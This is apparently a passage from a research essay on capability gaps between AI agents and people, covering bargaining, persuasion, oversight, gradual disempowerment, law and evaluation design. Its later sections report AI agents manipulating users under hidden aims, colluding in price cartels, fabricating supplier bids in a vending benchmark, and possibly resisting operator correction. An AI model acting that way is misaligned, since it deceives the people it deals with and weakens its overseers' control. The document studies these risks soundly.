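One common measure of progress is the length of the tasks an agent can complete on its own, based on how long they take a human professional. Reid and colleagues show how quickly agents have improved using a chart of this kind from the research organisation METR, based mainly on software tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time. Suppose this length doubles every six months and one model is always six months behind another. When the leader can manage two-hour tasks, the other can manage one-hour tasks. Eighteen months later, the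 figures are 16 hours and 8 hours. The lag and the ratio haven't changed, but the difference has grown from one hour to eight.

Which measure matters depends on the interaction. If a job takes 12 hours and only one side's agent can do it, the difference in hours is important. In a short negotiation over a used bicycle, the same difference might not affect the price, because neither agent may need skills near its limit.

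Indices also compare models under the test's own conditions, whereas the gap between two agents depends partly on their surrounding software, as in the ARC-AGI-3 results. A better model also doesn't change the gap until somebody starts using it. If one company updates its agent monthly and another yearly, the gap between their agents could widen for eleven months and then suddenly close, even if both buy models from the same developer.

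An index can't show how two agents will treat each other, especially if their models come from different companies, as Liang and Xu's negotiations showed. It is therefore better to treat a change in the index as a reason to retest a pair of agents than as a prediction of which one will gain. Repeating the same matches after each update, with both agents set up as their owners use them, would show whether the change in scores affected the results.

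## Humans as the least capable participants

People also take part in multi-agent interactions. As AI agents improve, a person is more and more likely to be the least capable participant.

When a human is the least capable participant, what they stand to lose depends on their role. If an agent negotiates rents for a landlord, the landlord is its principal and a tenant who haggles with it is its counterparty. An employee of the letting company who reviews the agent's decisions is an overseer. A family down the street whose rent rises because of the agent's deals is a bystander.

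| Role | What the person can't do as well as the agent | What the gap costs | Where the taxonomies cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Principal** | Judge whether their own agent did well | A worse deal that the person may not notice | Hammond and colleagues discuss unequal access to good agents, but outside their ten headings |
| **Counterparty** | Negotiate, or recognise manipulation | Most of the gain from a deal | Hardly at all, and Reid and colleagues largely exclude customers who haggle with a company's agent |
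| **Overseer** | Keep up with the agent or understand its work | Control, with most of the harm falling on others | Reid and colleagues list agents that outpace human review, and Hammond and colleagues cover attacks on overseers |
| **Bystander** | Take part in the deal or trace who caused the harm | Higher prices or lost opportunities | Mainly under collusion, which requires the agents to cooperate |

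Saeri and colleagues warn that the incentive to address AI risks is weaker because those most vulnerable to the risks are not those most responsible for addressing them.

### People who bargain with AI

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in an Osaka laboratory divide 100 points with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. One player made an offer, the other could accept it or make a counteroffer, and the first could then make a final offer. Each additional round cut the value of the first player's points by 40% and the second player's by 60%.

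These rules strongly favour the first player. At the final stage, that player could demand all 100 points, which would be worth 36 by then (100 × 0.6 × 0.6). To prevent this, the second player would have to offer 60 points at the middle stage (60 × 0.6 = 36), and the remaining 40 would be worth only 16 (40 × 0.4). If both players cared only about their own points, the second player would therefore accept an opening offer of 16.

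GPT-5.4 didn't exploit this advantage. When it went first, it offered 40 points in 253 of 260 games. It also rejected 41 offers, and in 40 of those cases its counteroffer would have left it with less than the offer it refused, after accounting for the loss from delay.

The people in the experiment offered the AI slightly less than they offered another person, averaging 38.2 points compared with 41.7. They accepted offers below 50 about equally often from an AI (86.0%) and from a person (85.3%). The acceptance rate rose to 97.6% when the AI's earnings might go to another participant, presumably because refusing would then hurt a person.

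Fu and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people played retailers and language models played suppliers. The results mostly resembled bargaining between people, but the models got higher wholesale prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

There is little evidence yet that people do badly when they bargain directly with AI. But the Osaka experiment probably reflects GPT-5.4's disposition more than its ability. The instructions explained the rules, and a company could tell or train its agent to be much tougher.

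### People whom AI tries to persuade

An agent that can change what a person wants may not need to bargain well. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI agents. One tried to help the person, one had a hidden aim of influencing them, and one also used established psychological tactics. The figures show how often people moved towards harmful options:

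| Type of decision | Helpful agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and psychological tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, such as purchases | 35.8% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Emotional, such as resolving a conflict | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The hidden aim raised the rate by 26 to 30 percentage points, and the psychological tactics did not raise it further. A company could therefore do a lot of harm just by giving its agent the wrong goal.

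It is less clear whether AI is more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of only 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The results varied with the circumstances. In an experiment that began in August 2025, four models moved people's answers on immigration by an average of 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for human persuaders (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026).

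Personal information may increase the effect. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study of 900 people by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 had personal information about the people it was trying to persuade. Its odds of success were 81.2% higher than those of human persuaders without such information. If the human persuaders had succeeded half the time, GPT-4 would have succeeded about 64% of the time.

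Even an AI that is only as persuasive as a person could leave customers worse off. Few shops can afford a salesperson for every $10 purchase, but they can run a copy of an agent for every customer. These studies also used models that developers have since surpassed.

### The two gaps in delegation

A person who faces a capable agent can get a capable agent of their own, but this creates a gap between the person and their own agent. Suppose the person scores 30 on a scale of bargaining skill and the other side's agent scores 90. If the person's agent scores 50, their side is 40 points behind in the negotiation, and the person is 20 points behind their own agent. If the person's agent scores 90, the first gap closes but the second grows to 60. The better agent is worth having if it is loyal and understands what the person wants, but the person is less able to check whether it meets those conditions.

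Some failures are easy to spot. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's HAI institute, mentions a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically costs $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount and then agreed to pay $900. A buyer with no budget in mind might have been pleased with the same deal.

A deal that is merely worse than it could have been is harder to notice, and people with the weaker agent in Project Deal generally didn't notice. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) points out that they could see only the deal they got.

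People who can't judge good advice may also make it less useful. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person valued the colours differently and knew only their own values. They played one game with each of three kinds of optional AI help, all based on the same model. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the person's own plan, and a delegate moved on the person's behalf.

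In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of the maximum possible gain. Access to the delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, while the adviser and the coach made little difference. Yet 44% of participants said they would choose the adviser for a future game, and only 19% said they would choose the delegate. Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the difference in results to a "human filter", meaning that people changed or ignored the AI's suggestions and went back to cautious swaps that looked even.

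The delegate's benefit is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several kinds of help. People also had only 60 seconds a turn, and the AI took about ten seconds to respond, which may have discouraged them from considering its advice. The delegates don't seem to have exploited people who played without help. Zhu, Thain and colleagues estimate that these people gained 21.6% more when others used delegates, because the delegates proposed better trades.

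Using an agent can also put a person at a social disadvantage. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played in groups of three, in which any two players could agree on how to split 12 points. All the players were human, but their opponents' screens labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. They were left out of more deals, but about 71% of the shortfall came from worse terms in the deals they joined.

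The shortfall was about the same whether the instructions described the AI as acting for a human (£0.148 a round) or as independent (£0.160). In the Osaka experiment, by contrast, people became more accepting if a person might benefit. This may be because the people in Osaka knew their own pay could depend on an AI's earnings, whereas Godazgar and colleagues changed only the AI's description.

A person might still reasonably use an imperfect agent. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents in markets, describes users as giving up some decision quality to save effort. Someone might accept losing $2 on a purchase to save 20 minutes, but to choose sensibly, they need to know that the loss is $2 rather than $40. A strict spending limit or a record of typical prices would help, even if the person doesn't understand how the agent negotiates.

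### Overseers and bystanders

People may be too slow to oversee an agent even when they can still understand its work. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 deals a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one. In an eight-hour day, the person can check 96, fewer than a tenth. People were also too slow to supervise the trading algorithms in the flash crash. Other AI systems can do some of the checking, but the games that Engels and colleagues studied suggest that weaker overseers would often fail against a much stronger system.

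Baronchelli points out that nobody authorises the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of deals, although principals authorise the individual deals their agents make. Bystanders have even less control than principals, because nobody asks them to approve anything.

People without agents may also be at a disadvantage. Baronchelli cites an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants chose between comparable products or academic papers based on their descriptions. The assistants preferred descriptions written by language models more strongly than human evaluators did. If employers' agents have the same preference, people who write their own job applications could be passed over for people who use AI.

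### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of concern to whole societies. They argue that people could lose nearly all their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system setting out to take it. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
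2. AI reduces that need by doing the same things better or more cheaply.
3. Competition punishes companies and states that keep people in these roles.
4. People therefore lose influence in one area after another, and each loss makes the others harder to prevent.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that institutions treat people well because they need them. States funded by oil rather than taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and governments have expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. But need isn't the only reason. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. States also support pensioners who no longer work, but pensioners vote and have working relatives, so this doesn't show how a state would treat a population it hardly needed.

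It is less certain whether AI will remove the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to others, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete across nearly all mental work. One sign of this would be a fall in workers' share of national income, which they say has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. Rising wages wouldn't refute their view, because in the simple model they present, wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while some essential jobs still required people, those people would keep some leverage.

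The strength of competitive pressure depends on how much it costs to keep people involved. If human review adds 1% to a company's costs, customers may not care. If it adds 40%, the company may not survive unless its rivals have to do the same. A law can impose the same requirement on every company in a country, but it can't bind companies abroad. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more value such a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it. In the chip-trading experiment, people preferred to keep control, but they seem to have earned less by doing so.

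The last step is the most speculative. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people have money but depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. But influence can also protect people, as when voters elect governments that restrain powerful companies. The tobacco industry's campaign to shape laws and public opinion shows that economic power can spread into politics and culture, but not that it usually wins. The conclusion depends on harmful influence spreading faster than people can use their remaining power to resist it.

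Human disempowerment can be relative or absolute. If a person's income doubles from $50,000 to $100,000 while the economy grows a hundredfold, they can buy more of most things but have a fiftieth of their former share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

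This can happen without any agent exploiting anyone in a particular deal. The scenario resembles the fishing example, since each company or state gains by automating, regardless of what the others do. If everyone would be better off slowing down together, the scenario would meet Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict, but that label wouldn't show that people were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues find a closer match in Critch and Russell's framework, which includes a gradual handover of control driven by competition.

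### Would people still have useful work?

One reply is that people can earn a living even if AI is better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or make 50 care visits, while a person can write 1 report or make 5 visits. The AI system gives up 2 reports for each visit it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a report. If people make the visits and trade each one for a report, a person gets 5 reports for an hour's work instead of 1, and the AI system's owner gives up 1 report per visit instead of 2. Wages could even rise, because a richer economy can pay more for visits.

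Comparative advantage supports human wages only while AI capacity is scarce. If an AI system's owner can cheaply run another copy, using AI for a visit no longer takes it away from writing reports. Suppose an extra visit by the AI system costs $0.10 in computing and equipment. A person who makes 5 equally good visits an hour then can't charge more than $0.50 an hour. Comparative advantage ensures that trade benefits both sides at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on.

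The reply is therefore strongest if computing power or robots stay scarce, or if customers specifically want a human. Employing people must also cost less in supervision and delay than their work is worth. Even then, a job doesn't necessarily bring influence, since an economy that gets 1% of its output from people could withstand a strike much more easily than one that gets 60%.

### Would ownership be enough?

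People could also live on what AI systems earn, as retirees live on investments. If people own the systems, it may not matter that nobody needs human labour. This possibility challenges a central part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which treats work as the main source of people's economic power.

Ownership has to be widespread for this to help most people. If a thousand investors own nearly everything, humans are still in charge, but the other eight billion people depend on the investors' generosity or on taxes. Owners also need a state that protects their property, and they need to understand that property well enough to direct it. A shareholder who approves whatever an AI manager recommends has the same problem as a principal who can't judge an agent's work.

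Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but they still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of them stayed rich, so the example is better evidence of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment.

### Agents that bargain for everyone

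A more ambitious reply is to give everyone a capable agent. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, people affected by pollution could strike a deal with the polluter without regulation. Finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them usually costs too much. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI agents could remove most of these costs. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

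In one of Krier's examples, a family with an asthmatic child has an agent that charges diesel trucks for using their street. A truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of another route and either pays or reroutes the truck. In another example, the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a price for accepting a factory's extra emissions. People who would never have had the means to organise would then have real bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues also list AI delegates that faithfully represent people as one possible remedy.

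Krier acknowledges that the system needs several things in order to work:

- **Good agents for everyone.** Krier suggests public funding, on the model of public defenders, and expects costs to fall until agents are as evenly spread as phones, where a billionaire's is no better than anyone else's. But another person's better phone doesn't make yours worse, while another person's better negotiator might. A reader's comment on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, objects that the system could still favour the rich because they would have better agents.
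- **Fair starting rights.** The family can charge the truck only if it has a right to clean air. Otherwise it would have to pay the truck to stay away. A poor farmer might also sell such a right cheaply just because they need cash. Krier would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics.
- **Enforcement.** Courts have to make the truck's owner pay. The state itself is harder to bind, because nobody stands above it to enforce its promises. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would make abuses more costly.
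- **Loyal agents.** Krier expects users to abandon disloyal agents quickly once switching is easy. This requires them to notice the disloyalty, and the participants in Project Deal didn't notice even a difference in skill.

Making bargaining effortless could also remove useful information. Another reader points out that AI has made it so easy to send tailored job applications that an application no longer shows that someone is keen on the job.

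Researchers are starting to test these ideas. Obadia (2026) sets out a programme for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency built around agents that act as people's "faithful representatives". Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a small trial, inspired partly by Krier's essay, in which agents will propose dinners for attendees and negotiate community decisions. The trial takes place at a friendly gathering, so it won't show whether the agents can protect people from a much stronger opponent.

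### How the law protects weaker parties

People have always had to deal with others who know more or can do more than they can, and the law gives them some protection. Three kinds of legal protection are particularly relevant to AI agents.

A fiduciary duty requires someone such as a lawyer or trustee to put a client's interests first and avoid conflicts of interest. It suits the capability gap between a person and their own agent because the client doesn't have to be able to judge the work. Krier describes the ideal agent as a "fiduciary extension of yourself". But an AI agent can't be sued or lose its licence, so a company would have to owe the duty, and it is unsettled when AI companies do. These companies would often face conflicts of interest. In Project Deal, every buyer and seller used an agent from the same company, whereas a law firm generally can't represent both sides of a negotiation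 without their informed consent.

Consumer law mainly protects counterparties. In the European Union, for example, people can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, and courts can strike out unfair standard terms. These rules work poorly when one side is more capable than the other. A right to cancel helps only people who realise in time that the deal was bad. Courts also generally can't review whether a clearly stated price is too high, though a stronger negotiator would usually profit through a high price. The rules on unfair terms are aimed at terms the consumer had no chance to negotiate, so a seller might argue that the rules don't apply if the consumer's agent haggled. Small businesses, such as suppliers that negotiate with a large retailer's agent, often get no consumer protection.

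Courts, notably in the United States, can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract under the doctrine of unconscionability. They usually look for both an unfair process, such as a party with no real choice, and very one-sided terms. A 95/5 split might qualify in an extreme case, but most losses to a stronger agent will be too small. Someone who overpays by $3 on 300 purchases loses $900, but no single purchase would shock a judge or justify a lawsuit. People also can't easily escape a contract by saying they never saw it, because under a model law adopted by nearly every US state, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

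All three protections also rely on someone recognising an unfair deal afterwards. When a doctor or a financial adviser harms a client, a court can call another expert to explain what went wrong. If no human expert can understand an agent's strategy, the court may have to rely on another AI system, whose judgement it can't easily check either.

Bystanders benefit least from these protections, because they have no contract to challenge and no agent that owes them loyalty. The family whose rent went up would have to rely on competition law, which usually requires evidence that the landlords or their agents coordinated.

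## Whether capability asymmetry belongs in a taxonomy as a category of its own

A capability gap can make all seven of the risk factors that Hammond and colleagues list better or worse, and some of the harm it does falls outside all ten of their headings. This doesn't settle whether it needs a heading of its own, because every addition makes a checklist longer and may overlap with what is already there. The argument for a separate category has three premises:

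1. A capability gap can change how much harm an interaction does while the agents' goals, information and connections stay the same.
2. The remedies for the existing risk factors don't remove the gap.
3. People can measure the gap well enough to act on it.

### Does a gap matter on its own?

The clearest support for a separate category comes from theory. In theory, a seller that plans ahead can exploit a buyer that only learns from past results, even if their goals, information and connections do not change.

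Experiments also support the premise, though the effect on how agents divide the gain can be small, as Liang and Xu found when they gave a buyer a stronger model from the same company. They put more emphasis on how capability affects the share of the available gain that the two agents realise together and how reliably they avoid contracts that lose money.

Some of those mistakes come from low capability rather than from a capability gap, since an agent that signs bad contracts may also sign them with an equally weak opponent. If a weak agent averages 45 units out of 100 against another weak agent and 35 against a strong one, only the 10-unit difference is due to the gap. The premise holds, but an evaluator who tests only mixed pairs could overstate the gap's effect.

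### Would the existing remedies remove it?

For information asymmetries, Hammond and colleagues suggest ways for agents to reveal and verify facts. These methods don't help a buyer's agent that can't interpret a car's sensor log. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) provides more direct evidence from negotiation experiments in which language models had information about the other side. When only one side had this information, that side often got less in return for its concessions. A template for proposing exchanges made the offers clearer but no more effective. The models seemed unable to make each concession depend on getting something back over several turns.

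Some of the other remedies do more to limit a stronger agent's advantage. An automatic pause in trading temporarily removes a fast agent's advantage, and limits on commitments prevent a strong agent from making certain threats. Hammond and colleagues also recommend testing agents with varied partners, including hostile ones. But an evaluator could follow this advice using opponents that have different aims and are all as capable as the agent being tested, and never learn how the agent copes with a stronger one.

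The premise is therefore too strong as stated. Several existing remedies reduce the harm from a capability gap, but safety planners could apply all of them without checking whether a gap exists.

### Can anyone measure it?

Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking how agent use varies by income and location, how far free agents trail paid ones on standard tasks, and how agents of different capability tiers perform against each other in controlled tests. Only the controlled tests measure what happens when unequal agents interact. They describe automated negotiation and large-scale delegation as still largely unmeasured.

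How precisely capability must be measured depends on the purpose. A marketplace that allowed agents to deal only with others within 100 Elo points of them would need very reliable ratings, which take many games to establish. A company deciding whether to deploy a purchasing agent can do without ratings by having it negotiate with the strongest model available and seeing how much the agent loses. The premise holds for this kind of test but not for rules that require an exact ranking.

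### Objections

A capability gap can belong on a list of risk factors even if it never causes harm by itself and only makes other causes worse, because a risk factor is something that makes failures more likely or more severe. That would be a good reason not to call the gap a failure mode. Two agents that want the same thing may work well together however unequal they are, but other risk factors also depend on circumstances. Private information does little harm between agents that are willing and able to share it, and a network only spreads errors that arise somewhere else.

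Others might prefer to treat capability as part of bargaining power or resources. Project Deal is evidence against this, since people with the better model got better prices from the same budget. Treating capability as a resource makes more sense over longer periods, because money can buy computing power and therefore capability. Capability also may not be the first thing to fix, since the costs of delay had a far larger effect than the choice of model in Liang and Xu's negotiations.

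Another objection is that who gets what is a matter of fairness, and safety researchers should focus on other kinds of harm. However, Hammond and colleagues already include collusion, and much of the harm from a price-fixing cartel is that money moves from buyers to sellers. They also call their division between safety, governance and ethics "somewhat artificial". Some capability gaps, such as one between an agent and its overseer, are clearly a safety concern. But the objection holds for many everyday cases. Paying $2 too much for a bag of ping-pong balls isn't a safety failure, and a category that included every lopsided deal would make the serious ones harder to find.

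One could also object that agents' abilities are too uneven to form a single capability gap. Sharp and colleagues divide an agent's quality into core intelligence, speed, reliability, tool use and disposition, and note that a change in one need not bring a change in the others. Cheaper computing could narrow a gap in intelligence while the companies that control databases and software platforms preserve a gap in tool use. The number of agents also matters, since several limited agents can sometimes outperform one better agent, particularly if they differ from one another.

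Capability asymmetry can still be a category when each agent is better at different tasks, although a single score can't describe the gap. Information asymmetry also covers cases where two negotiators each have private information that the other lacks. An entry for capability gaps would likewise have to specify the task and which side is ahead.

### Four possible designs

Adding capability asymmetry as an eighth risk factor is the simplest change, because Hammond and colleagues say their list isn't exhaustive. Safety planners would then test mixed populations of strong and weak agents and ask which model each agent runs on. They would have to keep capability asymmetry separate from information asymmetry, although Reid and colleagues combine the two. They might also check for it in isolation and overlook how it changes the other seven factors.

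Capability asymmetry could be a parameter applied to every existing risk factor, with planners varying the capability gap as they test each one. This fits the evidence that a wider gap makes some problems worse and others, such as clashes between rival commitments, less likely. But testing seven factors with weak, strong and mixed pairs of agents takes 21 sets of tests instead of seven, or 28 if the agents in the mixed pairs also swap roles.

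If exploitation were a fourth failure mode, planners would look for lopsided outcomes, set minimum standards for the agents that represent people, and build agents that can withstand stronger ones. But exploitation doesn't fit neatly into the grid of failure modes. The 95/5 bargain belongs in the same cell as conflict, because cooperation is desirable and the agents' goals are mixed. A deal that gives one side 70 units and the other 10, and wastes 20, would count as both conflict and exploitation. Planners would also need a rule for when exploitation is acceptable, since using an opponent's weaknesses is a normal part of chess and business.

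Capability asymmetry could stay under ethics, where Hammond and colleagues discuss agentic inequality. This keeps their taxonomy simple. Planners would then work mainly on access, for example by subsidising agents for people who can't afford good ones, and testing unequal agents together would remain optional.

The table shows whether each design covers four cases: the 95/5 bargain, the sensor log that a buyer's agent can't read, the agent that fights before its rival's upgrade, and the human overseer who can check fewer than a tenth of an agent's deals.

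| Case | Eighth risk factor | Parameter | Fourth failure mode | Under ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95/5 bargain** | Partly, because the outcome still isn't a failure | Partly, because the outcome still isn't a failure | Yes, given a standard for a fair deal | Partly, as inequality between people |
| **Unreadable sensor log** | Yes | Yes, under information asymmetries | No, because nobody exploits the buyer | No |
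| **Fight before an upgrade** | Yes, if the definition includes changing gaps | Yes, under commitment and trust | No, because the harm comes from fighting | No |
| **Slow human** | Yes, if the definition includes people | Yes, under destabilising dynamics | Only if the agent takes advantage of the delay | Mostly not |

Adding capability asymmetry as an eighth risk factor seems the best single change. It would cover as many cases as making asymmetry a parameter but require much less testing, and planners could still vary the capability gap for the few factors where it matters most. But the taxonomy still wouldn't count the 95/5 bargain as a failure, because a risk factor counts only if it leads to one of the failure modes. Anyone who considers that bargain a safety problem would also have to add exploitation as a failure mode and define a fair deal.

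### Testing unequal agents together

Researchers have made more progress than AI companies in testing mixed populations. Project Deal and several bargaining studies paired stronger models with weaker ones, but such tests rarely appear in system cards, the documents in which companies report their tests of new models. In August 2026, Anderson wrote that, apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards was Vending-Bench Arena, in which models run competing vending-machine businesses.

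A version in which a model runs its business alone also tests resistance to exploitation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it includes adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is how much money the agent has after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. It doesn't separate losses to the suppliers from losses to the agent's own poor planning. Repeating the year with honest suppliers would help separate them. If the agent finished with $7,000 when some suppliers were adversarial and $10,000 when all were honest, the adversarial suppliers cost it $3,000.

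Companies would also have to test their agents against one another's. Reid and colleagues recommend agreements that require participants to join such tests in a shared environment. Hammond and colleagues warn that commercial secrecy could hinder this testing, and suggest that governments help companies coordinate through AI safety institutes.

### Disclosing which model is acting

Disclosure requirements are mostly still proposals. Reid and colleagues note that a company can't observe which model another company's agent uses unless a shared agreement requires disclosure. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes a transparency rule that would make agents disclose their principals and purpose, but not their capabilities.

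Naming an agent's model publicly could backfire, because it would help stronger agents choose whom to target and practise against the same model beforehand. It may be safer to tell the marketplace operator instead, which could check whether agents on a particular model keep losing. The agent's principal should know too, since people who don't realise their model is weaker can't choose to pay for a better one.

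### Minimum standards for people's agents

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if other people have better agents or more of them. They leave open how good a basic agent would have to be. A government could provide the agent or subsidise private ones, and they say several jurisdictions are already considering public AI infrastructure. They warn that relying on a single provider could weaken competition and make it hard to switch.

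A fixed minimum becomes less useful as other agents improve. If everyone's agent scores at least 50 on some scale and the best scores 80, the largest possible gap is 30 points. If the best then reaches 120, the largest possible gap is 70, although nobody's agent has got worse.

A minimum standard for outcomes is less sensitive to the opponent's ability. For example, the automatic profit check that Liang and Xu recommend would block contracts that lose the user money, but not the 95/5 split, because the weaker side still gains from it.

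### Building agents that withstand stronger ones

Hammond and colleagues call for agents that are "robust to the strategic efforts of more powerful agents", and there is some evidence that training can help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to haggle over 802 products from a data set of Amazon prices. When a deal was possible within the buyer's budget, its reward was

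(B − P)/(B − C),

where B is the buyer's budget, P is the agreed price and C is the seller's cost. A buyer with a $50 budget that paid $35 for something that cost the seller $30 would get 15/20, or 0.75. It got 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget.

Before training, the model's opening offers were close to its budget. It then learned to open very low, which led to deadlocks, and later learned to persuade sellers to accept its prices. The trained model captured more of the gain than leading models over ten times its size. It also did well against stronger sellers that weren't used in training and against sellers with hostile personas.

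A small agent can therefore learn to negotiate well against larger ones, at least when haggling over price. But facing unfamiliar sellers is an easier test than facing one trained specifically to beat the buyer. Researchers found KataGo's weaknesses by training opponents to beat it in this way. The reward also didn't depend on honesty. In Liu and colleagues' example of a valid reply, a buyer with a $50 budget tells the seller it can only pay $35. People bluff like this too, but training that protects a buyer from strong sellers may also teach it to take more from weak ones.

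Anthropic's experience suggests that resistance to adversaries can conflict with good behaviour. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, the company built Opus 4.8 without the business and robustness training that had contributed to Claude's misbehaviour. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, mentions some backsliding in adversarial situations and on prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads), and considers the omitted training the likely reason.

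Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in the vending simulations, where Opus 4.8 took part in price cartels less than earlier models did but also performed worse. Anthropic had omitted both the business training and the robustness training, so these results don't show which omission was responsible. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later set a Vending-Bench record with an average final balance of $11,182 but fabricated supplier bids in the process.

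Anderson also worries that pressure to resist exploitation may tie agents more closely to their current goals and make them less willing to accept correction from their operators. He thinks researchers are far from knowing how to train agents that both resist exploitation and accept correction. Developers could at least monitor the problem by testing each newly trained agent against both weaker and stronger opponents and checking whether it still stops when its operator tells it to.
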